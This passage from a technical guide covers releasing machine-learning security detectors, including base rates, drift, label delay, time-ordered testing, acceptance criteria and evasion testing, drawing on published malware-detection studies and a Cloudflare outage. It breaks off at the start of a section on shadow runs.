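# Releasing, monitoring and rolling back machine-learning security tools

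## What is released when a learned detector is released

A learned detector is a security program that uses a statistical model to classify items as harmless or malicious. Engineers collect past items with known verdicts, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its output comes close to those verdicts. The older method is the signature, a pattern that an analyst writes to match a known threat. Most antivirus products now use both.

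Organisations run learned detectors at several points. Malware detectors score files before those files run. Intrusion detectors score network connections or log records, and spam and phishing filters score email. Bot detectors score website requests by how likely they are to come from an automated program. A newer kind of tool, often built on a language model, sorts the alerts from all these detectors for analysts in the security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's systems.

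Some of these tools use a classifier, which trains on examples of both harmless and malicious items. Others use an outlier detector, which trains on normal activity and flags departures from it. Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues (2024) write in *Machine Learning (In) Security* that classifiers do well on known attacks and close variants but rarely catch new ones, while outlier detectors catch more new attacks but give analysts little explanation of why they flagged an item.

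### From a file to a decision

Before a learned detector can classify a Windows program, a piece of code called the feature extractor turns the file's bytes into a fixed-length list of numbers, called features. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) provides a dataset of 3.2 million files for testing malware detectors, along with a typical extractor that produces 2,568 numbers per file. These represent properties such as the file's size, how random its bytes look, which of 76 text patterns occur in it, how many certificates its digital signature carries and what warnings a standard parser raises.

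The model takes this list and returns a score for how likely the file is to be malicious. Someone must then choose a threshold, the score above which the tool alerts or blocks. With a threshold of 0.90, the tool quarantines a file that scores 0.93 and lets a file that scores 0.88 run. With a threshold of 0.85, it quarantines both.

Sometimes the vendor supplies the score and the customer sets the threshold. Cloudflare, which carries web traffic for other organisations' sites, gives each request a bot score from 1 to 99. According to its documentation page *Bot scores*, 1 means the request is almost certainly automated, 2 to 29 means it is likely automated, and 99 means it almost certainly came from a person. Unlike in the file example, scores below the cut-off are the suspicious ones. Site owners write their own rules to block low-scoring requests, let them through or ask the sender to prove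 they are human.

### Why the release is a bundle

A learned detector's verdict on a file depends on the trained model, the feature code, any preprocessing that cleans or rescales the data, the threshold and the surrounding configuration, such as size limits and lists of exceptions. Changing any of these can change the verdict. It therefore makes sense to release everything that must change together as a release bundle, under one version number.

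The model and the feature code depend on each other most closely. The extractor of Joyce and colleagues is the third version in its line. The second version produced a list of 2,381 numbers, and the third produces a longer one. A model trained on the older list cannot take the new one and will probably fail with an error message. A change that keeps the list's length but alters the meaning of one position is worse. The third version also put an existing group of general file features to a new use. A model that receives a file size where its training data held some other quantity will keep returning scores, without warning the operator that they are wrong.

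Researchers disagree about how often the feature code needs renewal. Ceschin and colleagues argue that extractors age along with models, because many use a vocabulary taken from the training data, such as a list of known software libraries. In a test on almost 350,000 Android apps, they rebuilt the extractor and model together whenever a drift alarm went off. This gave an F1 score of 75.05%, against 65.86% when they updated the model alone (F1 combines missed attacks and false alarms, and 100% is perfect). In *Is It Overkill?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues found almost no benefit from renewing the features, using Android apps from 2015 to 2021. A model retrained every month on a feature set fixed in early 2015 did as well as one with fresh features each month, although the data had grown from about 100,000 to 3.6 million distinct features.

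Differences in study design may explain much of the gap. Ceschin and colleagues retrained one model from scratch and only updated the other, so their gain mixes two effects. Chen and colleagues assumed plenty of correct verdicts for retraining, and in a further test they found that fresh features began to matter once the verdicts were noisy. A team can reasonably choose either policy, but if it renews the extractor, it has to ship a model trained on the new extractor's output at the same time.

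The bundle also includes data that the tool fetches while it runs. Cloudflare's bot model depends on a feature file, which lists the traits used to calculate the score. A database query rebuilds the file every five minutes to keep pace with new bots. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions made the query return duplicate rows, as Cloudflare (2025) reported that day. The file normally holds about 60 features, but the duplicates pushed it past a built-in limit of 200. Although nobody had released a new model, sites on the newer version of the company's traffic software returned errors, and on the older version every request got a bot score of zero. Customers with rules to block bots would have turned away large numbers of human visitors. The documentation says that a zero means the tool has not evaluated the request, but a simple rule that blocks every score under 30 blocks those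 requests too. The outage also cut the company's email filter off from a source of IP reputation data, which made its spam detection less accurate.

A threshold can become outdated even if nobody changes it. Cloudflare used to release its bot models as fixed versions, months or years apart, but now retrains more often. It advises customers to review their rules periodically because scores can shift as the model changes. A cut-off of 30 may catch different traffic after retraining than it did before.

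### False alarms, missed attacks and the base rate

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the tool flags, and recall is the share of real attacks that it flags. An analyst looking at an alert needs to know the precision, which is the chance that the alert is a real attack. Precision depends on the false-positive rate, recall and the base rate, which is the share of all items that are malicious.

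Suppose a detector with 99% recall scores 10 million events a day, 100 of them malicious. It flags 99 attacks and misses one. The false-positive rate determines how many of the 9,999,900 harmless events reach an analyst.

| False-positive rate | False alerts a day | True alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 100,000 | 99 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | about 10,000 | 99 | 1% |
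| 0.01% | about 1,000 | 99 | 9% |
| 0.001% | about 100 | 99 | 50% |

In general, with base rate *b*, recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*:

precision = *b* × *r* / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

When attacks are rare, at least half of the alerts are real only if the false-positive rate *f* is at most about *b* × *r*, which is one in 100,000 in this example. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, hides this problem. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the tool is right on about 99.99% of events, but a tool that never flags anything would be right on about 99.999%.

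People tend to forget the base rate when they judge such figures, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies this to security with a hypothetical site that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. With perfect recall and a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, about 66% of alarms are real. Lowering recall to 70% reduces that share to 58%, whereas keeping recall perfect and raising the false-positive rate to one in 1,000 reduces it to 2%. At that point, Axelsson thought, nobody would care when the alarm went off. For *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020), Arp, Quiring and colleagues surveyed researchers who had written security papers, and 77% of the 49 who answered agreed that the fallacy occurs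 frequently in the field.

Axelsson's inputs were guesses, but measurements now exist. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied 115 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 at the security operations centre of an American supercomputing facility. The centre's analysts faced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and about 0.01% of alerts were connected to a successful attack. That 0.01% is the base rate for a tool that sorts alerts. It comes from a single site with an unusually open network, so other sites should measure their own.

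In the same data, it is unclear which alerts count as "harmless". Some 49% were benign triggers, meaning correct detections of activity with an innocent business explanation, and at least 27% were failed attacks. A team has to decide how to count both groups before it can compute a false-positive rate. For alert-sorting tools, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) also defines an uninvestigated rate, the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision. This rate matters because an attack left in an unread backlog is effectively missed.

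### How accuracy changes after release

A detector can pass its tests in March and fail in September even though no part of the bundle has changed. The usual reason is drift, a change over time from the training data, either in the data a model sees or in what those data mean. *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) sets out the standard distinctions between types of drift. Here, *x* stands for an item's features and *y* for its true verdict.

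A change in the inputs alters *p(x)*, the distribution of the features. A new version of a popular compiler can change the features of thousands of harmless programs at once. A change in the mix of classes alters *p(y)*, the base rate. If the 100 daily attacks in the worked example fell to 10, a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.001% would still raise about 100 false alerts, and the share of its alerts that were real attacks would drop from 50% to 9% even though the detector was no worse. A change in meaning alters *p(y|x)*, the probability of a verdict given the features. If intruders adopt a remote-support program that only the help desk used last year, the right verdict changes while the features stay the same.

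Alam and colleagues observe that these shifts are hard to tell apart in a finite sample, and that security researchers commonly call all of them "concept drift". Other work, including *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026), reserves that name for the change in meaning. The paper notes that the model's dividing line between harmless and malicious can become wrong even when the distribution of the data stays the same. A drift test that compares only inputs will not detect such a change.

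Attackers can deliberately cause any of these shifts. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (Kalný, Jureček and Stamp, 2026) draws on earlier work to distinguish deliberate evasion, such as encrypting or repacking the code, from the ordinary evolution of malware (bug fixes, new functions) and changes in the software its developers build with. Malware developers often submit early versions to public detection tools to test them, according to research cited in *Trident* (2026). Evasion can also be simple. Ceschin and colleagues report that wrapping malware inside another program and adding data from harmless software changed the verdict from malicious, at 92% average confidence, to harmless, at 93%.

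Drift of this kind mainly affects the detection of malware. On two Android datasets, Alam and colleagues found that models were consistently less confident about malware than about harmless apps as time went on. Recall therefore tends to fall while the false-positive rate holds steady. The operator may see fewer alerts and no complaints from users, which can look like good performance.

### Verdicts that arrive late

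Only labels can show that recall has fallen. A label is the accepted verdict on whether an item is malicious or harmless, and label delay is the time between seeing the item and having a trustworthy label. Alam and colleagues attribute the delay to a shortage of human analysts and, to a lesser extent, of sandboxes, the isolated machines that run suspect files and record what they do. *TESSERACT* (2024) quotes an estimate that an average company could label 80 items a day by hand. At that pace, one day's alerts in the worked example, about 1,100 at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, would take nearly two weeks to label.

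Early labels can also be wrong. Many teams take them from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with about 70 antivirus products. Its verdicts may take weeks or months to settle, according to studies cited in *SEED* (2026). Joyce and colleagues collected 6,315 malicious files that none of those products flagged at first. A team that judged its own detector against the first day's verdicts would have recorded every correct detection among them as a false alarm. In *Towards more realistic evaluations*, Botacin and Gomes list label delay as one way laboratory tests of malware detectors differ from real use.

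*On the impact of industrial delays when mitigating distribution drifts* describes similar delays in labelling and deployment in financial systems. Unlike a loan default, which eventually appears in the lender's records, a successful intrusion may never be discovered. Randomly checking unflagged events helps little when attacks are so rare. The one missed attack in the worked example is among almost 10 million unflagged events, and a company labelling 80 a day would need more than three centuries to check them all. Meanwhile, the attacker can reuse whatever got through. Kalný and colleagues conclude that the most common drift detectors, which monitor a model's error rate, are of limited use against malware because they need true labels immediately.

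A team first sets its acceptance criteria and builds a test for them. It then tries the new bundle in a shadow run, on live data with the bundle's decisions switched off. It releases the bundle to a small group of machines, called the canary, and then to larger groups, called rings. Once the bundle is live, the team watches for drift and missed attacks, re-tests on a schedule, and decides whether a proposed replacement, the challenger, should take over from the current bundle, the incumbent. If a release goes wrong, the team returns to the last known good bundle. At every step, it keeps records so that someone else can judge the decision later.

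## Setting acceptance criteria and building the test that checks them

Acceptance criteria are the limits that a release bundle must meet before a team installs it on live systems. The team should write them down before anyone sees a test result, because people who have spent months on a model can usually find a reason to accept it when it narrowly fails. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) describes a test plan of this kind for a tool that ranks suspicious Windows files for investigators. The researchers set the validation period, the range of malware shares and the number of repetitions before testing begins, and report them with the results.

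### Deriving the limits from costs

For a tool that raises alerts, the limit on false alarms comes from the analysts' time. Take the earlier example of a detector that scores 10 million events a day, 100 of them malicious. Suppose five analysts can each deal with 40 alerts a day, or 200 in total. At 99% recall, 99 of those alerts will be real attacks, so the team has time for about 101 false ones. Dividing 101 by the 9,999,900 harmless events gives a maximum false-positive rate of about one in 100,000. With *A* for the alerts that the team can handle, *T* for the real attacks among them and *H* for the harmless items:

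maximum false-positive rate = (*A* − *T*) / *H*

A tool that blocks items without asking anyone puts the cost on users instead. Here the team can compare two average costs. If an item has a probability *p* of being malicious, blocking it costs (1 − *p*) times the harm of a wrong block, and letting it through costs *p* times the harm of a missed attack. Blocking is cheaper when:

*p* > harm of wrong block / (harm of wrong block + harm of missed attack)

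Suppose a wrong block costs $50 in lost work and help-desk time, and a missed attack costs $5,000 on average. The tool should then block anything with more than about a 1% chance of being malicious.

The team cannot set the threshold at 0.01, because a score is not the probability that a live file is malicious. Engineers often train on data in which about half the files are malware. At best, a score of 0.90 then means odds of 9 to 1 that a file is malicious when half of all files are. If only one live file in 1,000 is malicious, those odds shrink by a factor of 999, and the probability is about 0.9%. The threshold for a 1% probability is therefore about 0.91. This works only if the scores match real frequencies, so the team has to check, on balanced data kept out of training, that about nine in ten files with a score near 0.90 are malware.

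Averages also hide the rare block that does enormous damage. Quarantining one person's game does little harm, but quarantining a file that every computer needs to start can stop a whole company. The list below therefore includes a set of critical items with a separate rule that allows no errors.

Few teams can put a credible price on a missed attack, but they can work out how many extra false alarms come with each extra catch. *TESSERACT* includes a procedure that tries different shares of malware in the training data and keeps the version that scores best on a chosen measure while an error rate stays under a cap. When the goal was recall, the cap was a false-positive rate of 5%. For Drebin, a detector of malicious Android apps, the procedure raised the malware share in training from 10% to 50%. Over two years of test data, the number of missed malicious apps fell from 3,851 to 1,793, while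 false alarms rose from 965 to 3,728. That is about 1.3 extra false alarms for each extra catch, which most security teams would gladly accept. However, one in ten apps in that data was malware. At the base rate of the 10-million-event example, the same change would add about 15,000 false alarms for each extra catch.

### A model list of criteria

The limits in this table are examples for a detector that scans files on office computers. Another team would set different limits based on its own costs.

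| Criterion | Example limit | What the test uses |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | Under 1 in 100,000, with 95% confidence | Harmless files that arrived after the training period |
| Recall at that threshold | At least 80% | Malware from the same later period |
| Results per group | Recall at most 10 points below the overall figure for any customer group, file type or large attack family | A separate result for each group |
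| Critical items | No errors | A fixed list of files that must never be blocked |
| Speed and memory | 99% of files within 0.2 seconds, using under 300 MB | Timed runs on the slowest supported computer |
| Malformed input | A defined result for every file, and no crashes | Empty, truncated, corrupted and oversized files |
| Altered attacks | At least three-quarters of the recall on unaltered malware | Malware that testers have modified within stated limits |

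If the bundle is to replace one already in use, it also has to hold up against the incumbent on the same data.

Recall means little without the false-positive rate at which the team measured it. The standard model released with the EMBER2024 dataset catches 94.48% of test malware at a false-positive rate of 1%, according to *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026). It will catch less at a rate of one in 100,000, so a team that needs the stricter rate has to measure recall at that rate. Arp and colleagues recommend looking at the curve of recall against false positives only up to the false-positive rate that people can handle in practice.

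A tool can score well overall and still work badly for one group. In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) trained a detector called HCC on Android apps from Google Play and other stores, mixed according to each store's real share, so most came from Google Play. Its F1 score was 0.80 on a test set with the same mix, but 0.83 on Google Play apps alone and 0.71 on apps from the other stores. A customer whose staff install apps from other stores would get noticeably worse protection than the overall score suggests. The gap was far larger when the training data came only from Google Play, with scores of 0.81 on that store's apps and 0.26 on the rest.

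The same reasoning applies to file types and attack families. The dataset of Joyce and colleagues covers six file formats and includes labels such as malware family and behaviour. A team can use it to find out, for instance, that its detector handles Windows programs well and PDF documents badly.

The team picks the critical items by hand, unlike the random samples used for the other criteria, so a clean result shows only that the tool handles those items correctly. The list might include operating system components, the company's own software, the backup and update tools and, for a bot filter, the crawlers of the main search engines. Whenever a wrong block causes an incident in production, the team should add the blocked item to the list.

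How fast a tool must be depends on where it runs. Ceschin and colleagues warn against applying the same criteria to online and offline uses. A scanner that checks each file before it opens has a fraction of a second, but one that searches an archive overnight can take much longer. Detectors with similar accuracy can differ greatly in speed. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 detectors of Windows malware on accuracy, performance on later files, resistance to altered attacks and speed. It measured speed on an ordinary processor, because most office computers lack the graphics chips that researchers use. The speed score is e to the power of minus the average time in seconds. The top-ranked model, which uses decision trees, scored 0.87, or about 0.14 seconds per file. Another detector, which runs its model on many altered copies of each file and takes a vote, matched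 it closely on accuracy (0.98 against 0.99) but scored 0.05 on speed, or about three seconds per file.

The benchmark averages the four scores into one. When the researchers left speed out, that slow detector rose from 22nd place to fourth. An average suits a ranking, but separate limits are safer for a release decision, because in an average a high score on one measure can make up for an unusable result on another.

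Tests on malformed input check what happens when data break the tool's assumptions. Attackers send such data deliberately, and harmless software produces them by accident. In *Trouble With Time*, Raff and Kapoor (2026) list malware whose header dates are zero or impossible, and note that such values can create blind spots in automated pipelines. Arp and colleagues warn that imprecise parsing may let an attacker hide malicious content. The test should include data that the tool fetches for itself. In November 2025, an oversized feature file broke Cloudflare's bot detector and caused an outage. Feeding a test system a file with too many entries can expose this kind of fault. The criterion should also state what the tool must return when it cannot score an item, since both letting the item through and blocking it have consequences.

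### How many harmless items the test needs

A detector that raises no false alarm in a test does not necessarily have a false-positive rate of zero. If its true rate is *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent harmless items without a single false alarm is (1 − *p*) to the power of *n*. The usual 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

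Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small rates, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

If a tool makes no errors on 3,000 harmless test items, its error rate on such items is below one in 1,000, with 95% confidence. Showing a rate below one in 100,000 with the same confidence takes about 300,000 items without an error.

A test of that minimum size is harsh on good models. A detector whose true rate is half the limit, or one in 200,000, would on average raise 1.5 false alarms in 300,000 items, and it has only a 22% chance of raising none. A larger test that tolerates a few errors gives the same assurance and fails fewer good models:

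| Errors allowed | Harmless items needed to show a rate under 1 in 100,000 | Chance that a model with half that rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 474,000 | 31% |
| 3 | 775,000 | 46% |
| 10 | 1,700,000 | 77% |

The team has to choose the row before running the test. If it starts with 300,000 items, sees one error and then keeps adding items until the result looks acceptable, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

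Public data rarely reach this scale. Raff and Kapoor report that the Windows part of the EMBER2024 test set contains about 540,000 files, half of them malware. A detector that raised no false alarms on the 270,000 harmless files would have shown a false-alarm rate below one in 90,000, which just misses the limit in the example. A company that runs its own detector has an advantage because it sees far more harmless items than any researcher can download.

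Measuring the false-alarm rate for each customer group requires separate samples from each group. Showing that the rate is under one in 100,000 for each of 20 groups would take 6 million harmless items, so a team can often verify only a looser limit per group, such as one in 10,000. The same rule applies to missed attacks. If a detector catches all 60 test samples of a new malware family, its miss rate for that family could still be as high as 5%.

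Rules that raise no false alarms in testing can still raise them later, as *Trident* shows. In that study, a language model wrote 13,998 rules, each describing suspicious behaviour by a program. The researchers kept a rule only if it matched the malware it came from, gave an error on fewer than 10% of files, finished within five minutes and flagged none of 7,006 harmless files. They rejected one rule, which looked for changes to internet proxy settings, because it flagged 158 of those files. The 8,648 remaining rules together flagged 1.6% of harmless files in the months that followed.

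Most of this comes from small error rates adding up across many rules. Finding no errors in 7,006 files shows only that a rule's error rate is probably below about one in 2,300. A rule with an error rate of two in a million passes the screening almost 99% of the time, and if the rules flagged different files, an average rate that low would still add up to 1.6%. The harmless files also came from a single month, so they included no later software. A team that combines many rules or models has to test the combination on items it did not use to choose those rules or models.

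The 3/*n* rule assumes independent items. Thirty versions of one installer provide much less evidence than thirty unrelated programs, because a detector that gets one version right will probably get the others right.

### Training on the past and testing on later data

Researchers used to test most security models the way others test image classifiers, by setting aside a random part of the data for testing and training on the rest. Cross-validation, a common refinement, repeats this with a different part set aside each time. With images, the order of the data seldom matters. Malware, however, comes in families of closely related files, and a random split almost guarantees that some members of each family end up in the training data. The detector can then score well by recognising relatives of files it has already processed, but after release it will face families that did not exist when it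 was trained.

The first version of *TESSERACT*, which its researchers presented in 2019, turned this observation into three constraints on a test. Every training item must be older than every test item. Within each period, the harmless and malicious test items must come from the same span of time. The share of malware in the test must also be close to its real share. The researchers then measured what happens when a test breaks the rules. They used 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious, and two published detectors, Drebin and MaMaDroid. These were the F1 scores:

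| How the test divided the apps | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Random mix of all three years | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Trained on newer apps, tested on older ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Harmless and malicious apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

The third row needs some explanation. If all the malware is older than the harmless apps, a model can separate the two using features found only in newer apps. The model then looks accurate even though it is only detecting an app's age.

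Because a detector's score changes from month to month, a single figure for a two-year test says little about when it fails. *TESSERACT* divides the test period into *N* slots, usually months, computes a score *f* in each and takes the area under the resulting curve. This is the area under time, or AUT:

AUT = (1 / (*N* − 1)) × the sum, for *k* from 1 to *N* − 1, of (*f*(*k*) + *f*(*k* + 1)) / 2

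Scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 in three successive months give an AUT of 0.7. The first two scores average 0.8, the last two average 0.6, and the AUT is the average of those two results. A detector that scores 1 every month has an AUT of 1. As a rule of thumb, the researchers keep at least 1,000 items in each slot.

This measure changed the ranking of the detectors. MaMaDroid had the best published F1 score, up to 0.99, but an AUT of only 0.32 over 24 months. Drebin reached 0.58 and a neural network using the same features reached 0.64, although Drebin did better for the first few months. The test should therefore span the time the team expects to keep the model in service. On this evidence, a team would choose Drebin if it replaces its model every quarter and the neural network if it does so every two years.

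An average over time can still hide one terrible month, so it makes sense to set a limit for the worst period as well. Ponte and colleagues object that AUT also gives a month with few files the same weight as a month with many, so they weight each period by its number of files.

Several of the same researchers later found that these constraints were not enough. Chow and colleagues ran five detectors on two well-known Android datasets that obey all three constraints and cover 2014 to 2018. Every detector had consistently higher F1 scores on one dataset than on the other. One cause was what they call temporal luck, meaning that the result depends heavily on the choice of training year. On one dataset, the detector MalScan had AUT scores of 0.45, 0.42 and 0.53 when trained on 2014, 2015 and 2016 and tested on the following year. When trained on 2017, it reached 0.83 and beat Drebin, which had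 won the other three comparisons by 0.10 to 0.33.

Their remedy is to move the split forward through the data, train and test again each time, and report the average and the spread. Drebin averaged 0.72 with a standard deviation of 0.06, while MalScan averaged 0.56 with a standard deviation of 0.16. This takes several training runs, but a team that plans to retrain regularly will need the same tooling anyway. The results also give the team a range for how far below the average its next release could score.

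Windows malware seems to change more slowly than Android malware, although the evidence is mixed. The extended version of *TESSERACT* found less drift in its Windows and PDF case studies. In *Trident*, an ordinary model's F1 score fell from 0.975 to 0.91 after one year. Ponte and colleagues reported a much steeper fall in models trained on files from 2017 or earlier. Their best model scored 0.99 on a random split of that data but 0.78 on files dated 2019 to 2022, and MalConv, a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes, fell from 0.99 to 0.52. The later files came from a different collection, so these drops combine the effects of time and a new source. The best models' scores also rose and fell from one period to the next instead of declining steadily.

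### Which date to trust

A time-ordered test depends on knowing when each item appeared, which is hard to establish. Every Windows program carries a date that is supposed to show when its developer built it. Raff and Kapoor compared this date with the date of first submission to VirusTotal, the file-scanning service, for almost 2.9 million files in EMBER2024. The two dates often differed, for harmless programs as well as malware. Attackers falsify the build date to mislead investigators. Legitimate developers sometimes replace it with a fixed value so that two builds of the same code are identical, or build on a machine whose clock is wrong.

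The two researchers then tried to predict the first-seen date from a file's contents, using several kinds of model. The errors were as long as a substantial part of the dataset's 16-month collection period, and no model could put the files in a useful order. A team therefore needs a date from outside the file. Even VirusTotal's date shows only that the file existed by then, and earlier research found that an antivirus company may see a file 100 days before VirusTotal does.

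This weakens Ponte and colleagues' time-based results, which relied on sorting the later files by build date. They used build dates because only a third of the files were on VirusTotal, and many of the submission dates there fell after the dataset's creators had collected the files. They dropped impossible dates and acknowledged that falsified dates could have distorted the results.

For Android apps, Chow and colleagues recommend dating each app by when a store published it. They found that in 2022, VirusTotal's dates for malware on Google Play matched the real upload dates hardly better than random dates did, and in 2023 they did no better. A company testing its own detector can avoid much of this trouble by using the date its systems first recorded each item, which is the earliest the item could have entered the company's training data.

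The test data also have to cover a period of time. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out that data from a single moment cannot show drift, however a researcher splits them, and advises making time coverage the first criterion when choosing a dataset.

### Class shares, sources and duplicates

The share of malware in the test affects precision and F1 but not recall or the false-positive rate, because recall is calculated only from malicious items and the false-positive rate only from harmless ones. In *TESSERACT*, the same model, a version of MaMaDroid, had an F1 score of 0.30 when 10% of the test apps were malicious and 0.96 when 90% were.

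The right share of malware depends on the setting. For Android, the researchers found estimates between 6% and 18.8% and settled on 10%. The extended version advises others to reassess that number regularly, and Chow and colleagues observed that it may no longer hold. The Windows triage plan at the start of this section keeps every harmless file and randomly drops malware until there is about one malicious file for every 55 harmless ones, a ratio an earlier study considered close to what companies see on their computers. The plan repeats the draw several times. Dropping malware is better than dropping harmless files because testing against a strict false-positive limit requires every harmless file available. Alternatively, a team can measure recall and the false-positive rate on all its data and compute precision for any base rate with the formula given earlier.

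Harmless and malicious items should also come from the same places. Arp and colleagues trained Drebin on 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese app stores, and it reached 96% recall. With malware from Google Play instead, recall fell to 85%, while accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%. One of the first model's five strongest signs of a harmless app was the web address of Google Play, so the model had partly learned to detect which store an app came from.

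This experiment is part of a wider study of why security research overstates its results. Arp and colleagues had two reviewers check each of 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common mistakes, with a third to settle disagreements. Every paper had at least three of the mistakes. In 90% of the papers, at least part of the data did not represent the real problem, which the researchers call sampling bias. In 73%, the training process used information that would not have been available in practice, which they call data snooping. Snooping includes training on data from the future and, less obviously, computing a word-frequency table over the whole dataset before splitting it. The percentages are rough because the sample is small and the reviewers chose it to be representative instead of drawing it at random. The problems have persisted, as Chow and colleagues found in 2025 when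 they examined 42 Android malware datasets and 40 broke at least three of the team's five recommendations.

Duplicates are another form of snooping. Removing identical files is not enough, because two different items can produce the same list of features. Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion*, had kept the rows of their network-traffic data strictly apart, but an audit found identical feature lists on both sides of the split. They repeated their two central experiments with each distinct list confined to one side. Most conclusions held, although two claims about particular methods became narrower. The practical step is to compare items by both content and features, and to keep each set of matches on one side of the split.

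Once a team removes duplicates from the test, a file found on 50,000 computers counts the same as a file found on one, even though a wrong verdict on it affects 50,000 times as many computers. The team should therefore report the false-positive rate both per distinct file and per computer.

### Labels, thresholds and the calendar

Test results depend on accurate labels, and recent labels are unreliable. *TESSERACT* cites evidence that antivirus verdicts settle after about a year, and Arp and colleagues recommend waiting for stable labels. But a team that waits a full year will be testing on year-old attacks. A compromise is to keep two test sets. The team uses the older set, whose labels have settled, to decide whether the release passes the strict limits. It uses the newer set, whose labels are provisional, for early warning of trouble, and scores that set again once its labels have settled.

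Arp and colleagues say that a test must not drop items with uncertain labels, such as those on which antivirus products disagree, because the detector will meet them in practice. *TESSERACT* excluded apps that one to three products had flagged. Chow and colleagues found that requiring four products to agree removes more than 56% of the flagged apps in the large public collection that both studies used. When they lowered the requirement on one dataset from 15 products to two, the AUT of the HCC detector fell from 0.84 to 0.77, and in the last 18 months of data it fell to 0.68. On a second dataset the effect was too small to distinguish from chance. They recommend a threshold of two, since a stricter one keeps mainly the malware that is easy to recognise.

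The team must also choose the detection threshold without looking at the test data. Arp and colleagues list tuning the threshold on the test set as a separate mistake, because it makes the tool look better in testing than it performs later. Teams usually choose the threshold on a third set, the validation set, taken from the last part of the training period. If that set contains a million harmless files, the threshold that exactly ten of them exceed gives a false-positive rate of one in 100,000. The team then applies that threshold unchanged to the test data.

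For a release planned for December 2026, the calendar might look like this:

| Period | Use |
|---|---|
| January 2025 to March 2026 | Training |
| April and May 2026 | Choosing the threshold and other settings |
| June to August 2026 | Main test, with at least three months for labels to settle |
| September to November 2026 | Second test, with provisional labels |

By December, the newest training data for the model in this example is eight months old, so many teams would retrain on everything before release. But only the older model has passed the test, and no later data remain to test the retrained one. The team can release the older model, or it can treat the test as evidence about its training procedure and rely on the next stages of release to check the new model.

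Two easy precautions protect the test. The first, used in the Windows triage plan, is to also run one random split of the same files through the same pipeline. The difference between the two results shows how much mixing old and new data inflates the score. The second is to limit how often anyone uses the main test set. If a release fails and the engineers adjust the model until it passes on the same files, those files have in effect become training data. Arp and colleagues advise splitting off the test data early and storing it separately until the final evaluation.

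### Testing against altered attacks

Ordinary test data contain past attacks, but an attacker who faces a new detector will change the attack until it gets through. Arp and colleagues consider testing for this mandatory and judged that more than half of the 30 papers they reviewed had not handled the threat properly. They recommend assuming an attacker who studies the particular tool and, where possible, knows how it works.

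An evasion test begins with malware the detector catches. The testers decide which kinds of change to allow, provided the program still works, and set a budget, such as the number of bytes they may add or replace and the number of times they may query the detector. An automated search then looks for changes within the budget that lower the detector's score. The result is a curve showing the share of malware the detector still catches as the budget grows. This work belongs in an isolated laboratory, and the altered files must stay there.

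Ponte and colleagues ran a test of this kind with 5,000 programs and up to 500 queries for each search, then expressed the curve as a robustness score from 0 to 1. The decision-tree model, which uses features designed by experts, scored 0.80. A buyer could not have seen the weakness of two other models from the ordinary test results. MalConv had tied with the decision-tree model at 0.99 on the random split, but its robustness score was 0.18. A detector that turns each file into a picture and classifies the picture had an F1 score of 0.97 on ordinary files and a robustness score of 0.01.

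Detectors built to guarantee resistance to small changes did not do better overall. The BBDnn network scored 0.79 without such protection and between 0.45 and 0.62 with it. The researchers lacked the computing power to attack the protected versions directly, so they reused altered files optimised against other models. A direct attack would probably have lowered the protected versions' scores further.

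Even the best of these numbers is optimistic, because the attackers in the test could see only the detector's answers and had a limited number of tries. The programs also came from the same period as the training data, when detectors perform best. A criterion for altered attacks should state the budget, the number of queries and the age of the malware. Without these, a figure such as "80% robust" has no clear meaning.

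### What a passed test cannot show

A test measures recall only on known attacks, because an attack that no product or analyst has identified is either missing from the data or labelled "harmless". EMBER2024 gives some idea of how much lower recall could be on unidentified attacks, because it includes a set of malicious files that no antivirus product caught at first. The model that caught 94.48% of ordinary test malware did substantially worse on this set. These files were eventually identified, and those that never are may be even harder to detect.

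The limit on false positives applies only to harmless items like those in the test. A hospital with old laboratory software, or a company that writes its own tools, may have files unlike any the vendor collected. For such a customer, finding no errors in 300,000 files from elsewhere proves very little. Errors also come in clusters. If a detector wrongly flags the new version of a popular program, thousands of computers raise alarms within hours, although the yearly average may stay under the limit.

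A test on stored data also does not exercise the whole release bundle as it will run. In production, a different version of a library may compute the model's features, or the system may load a configuration file that did not exist on the day of the test. Arp and colleagues advise deploying a system, where ethics and privacy allow, to observe conditions that a laboratory cannot reproduce, such as the diversity of real network traffic.

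## Shadow runs, staged rollout and sign-off

A bundle that has passed its tests still has to run on computers the testers have never seen. Staged rollout releases it to a few of those computers at a time, which limits the damage a fault can do before someone stops it. The usual order is a shadow run, a release to the team's own staff, a canary and then wider rings.

### The shadow run

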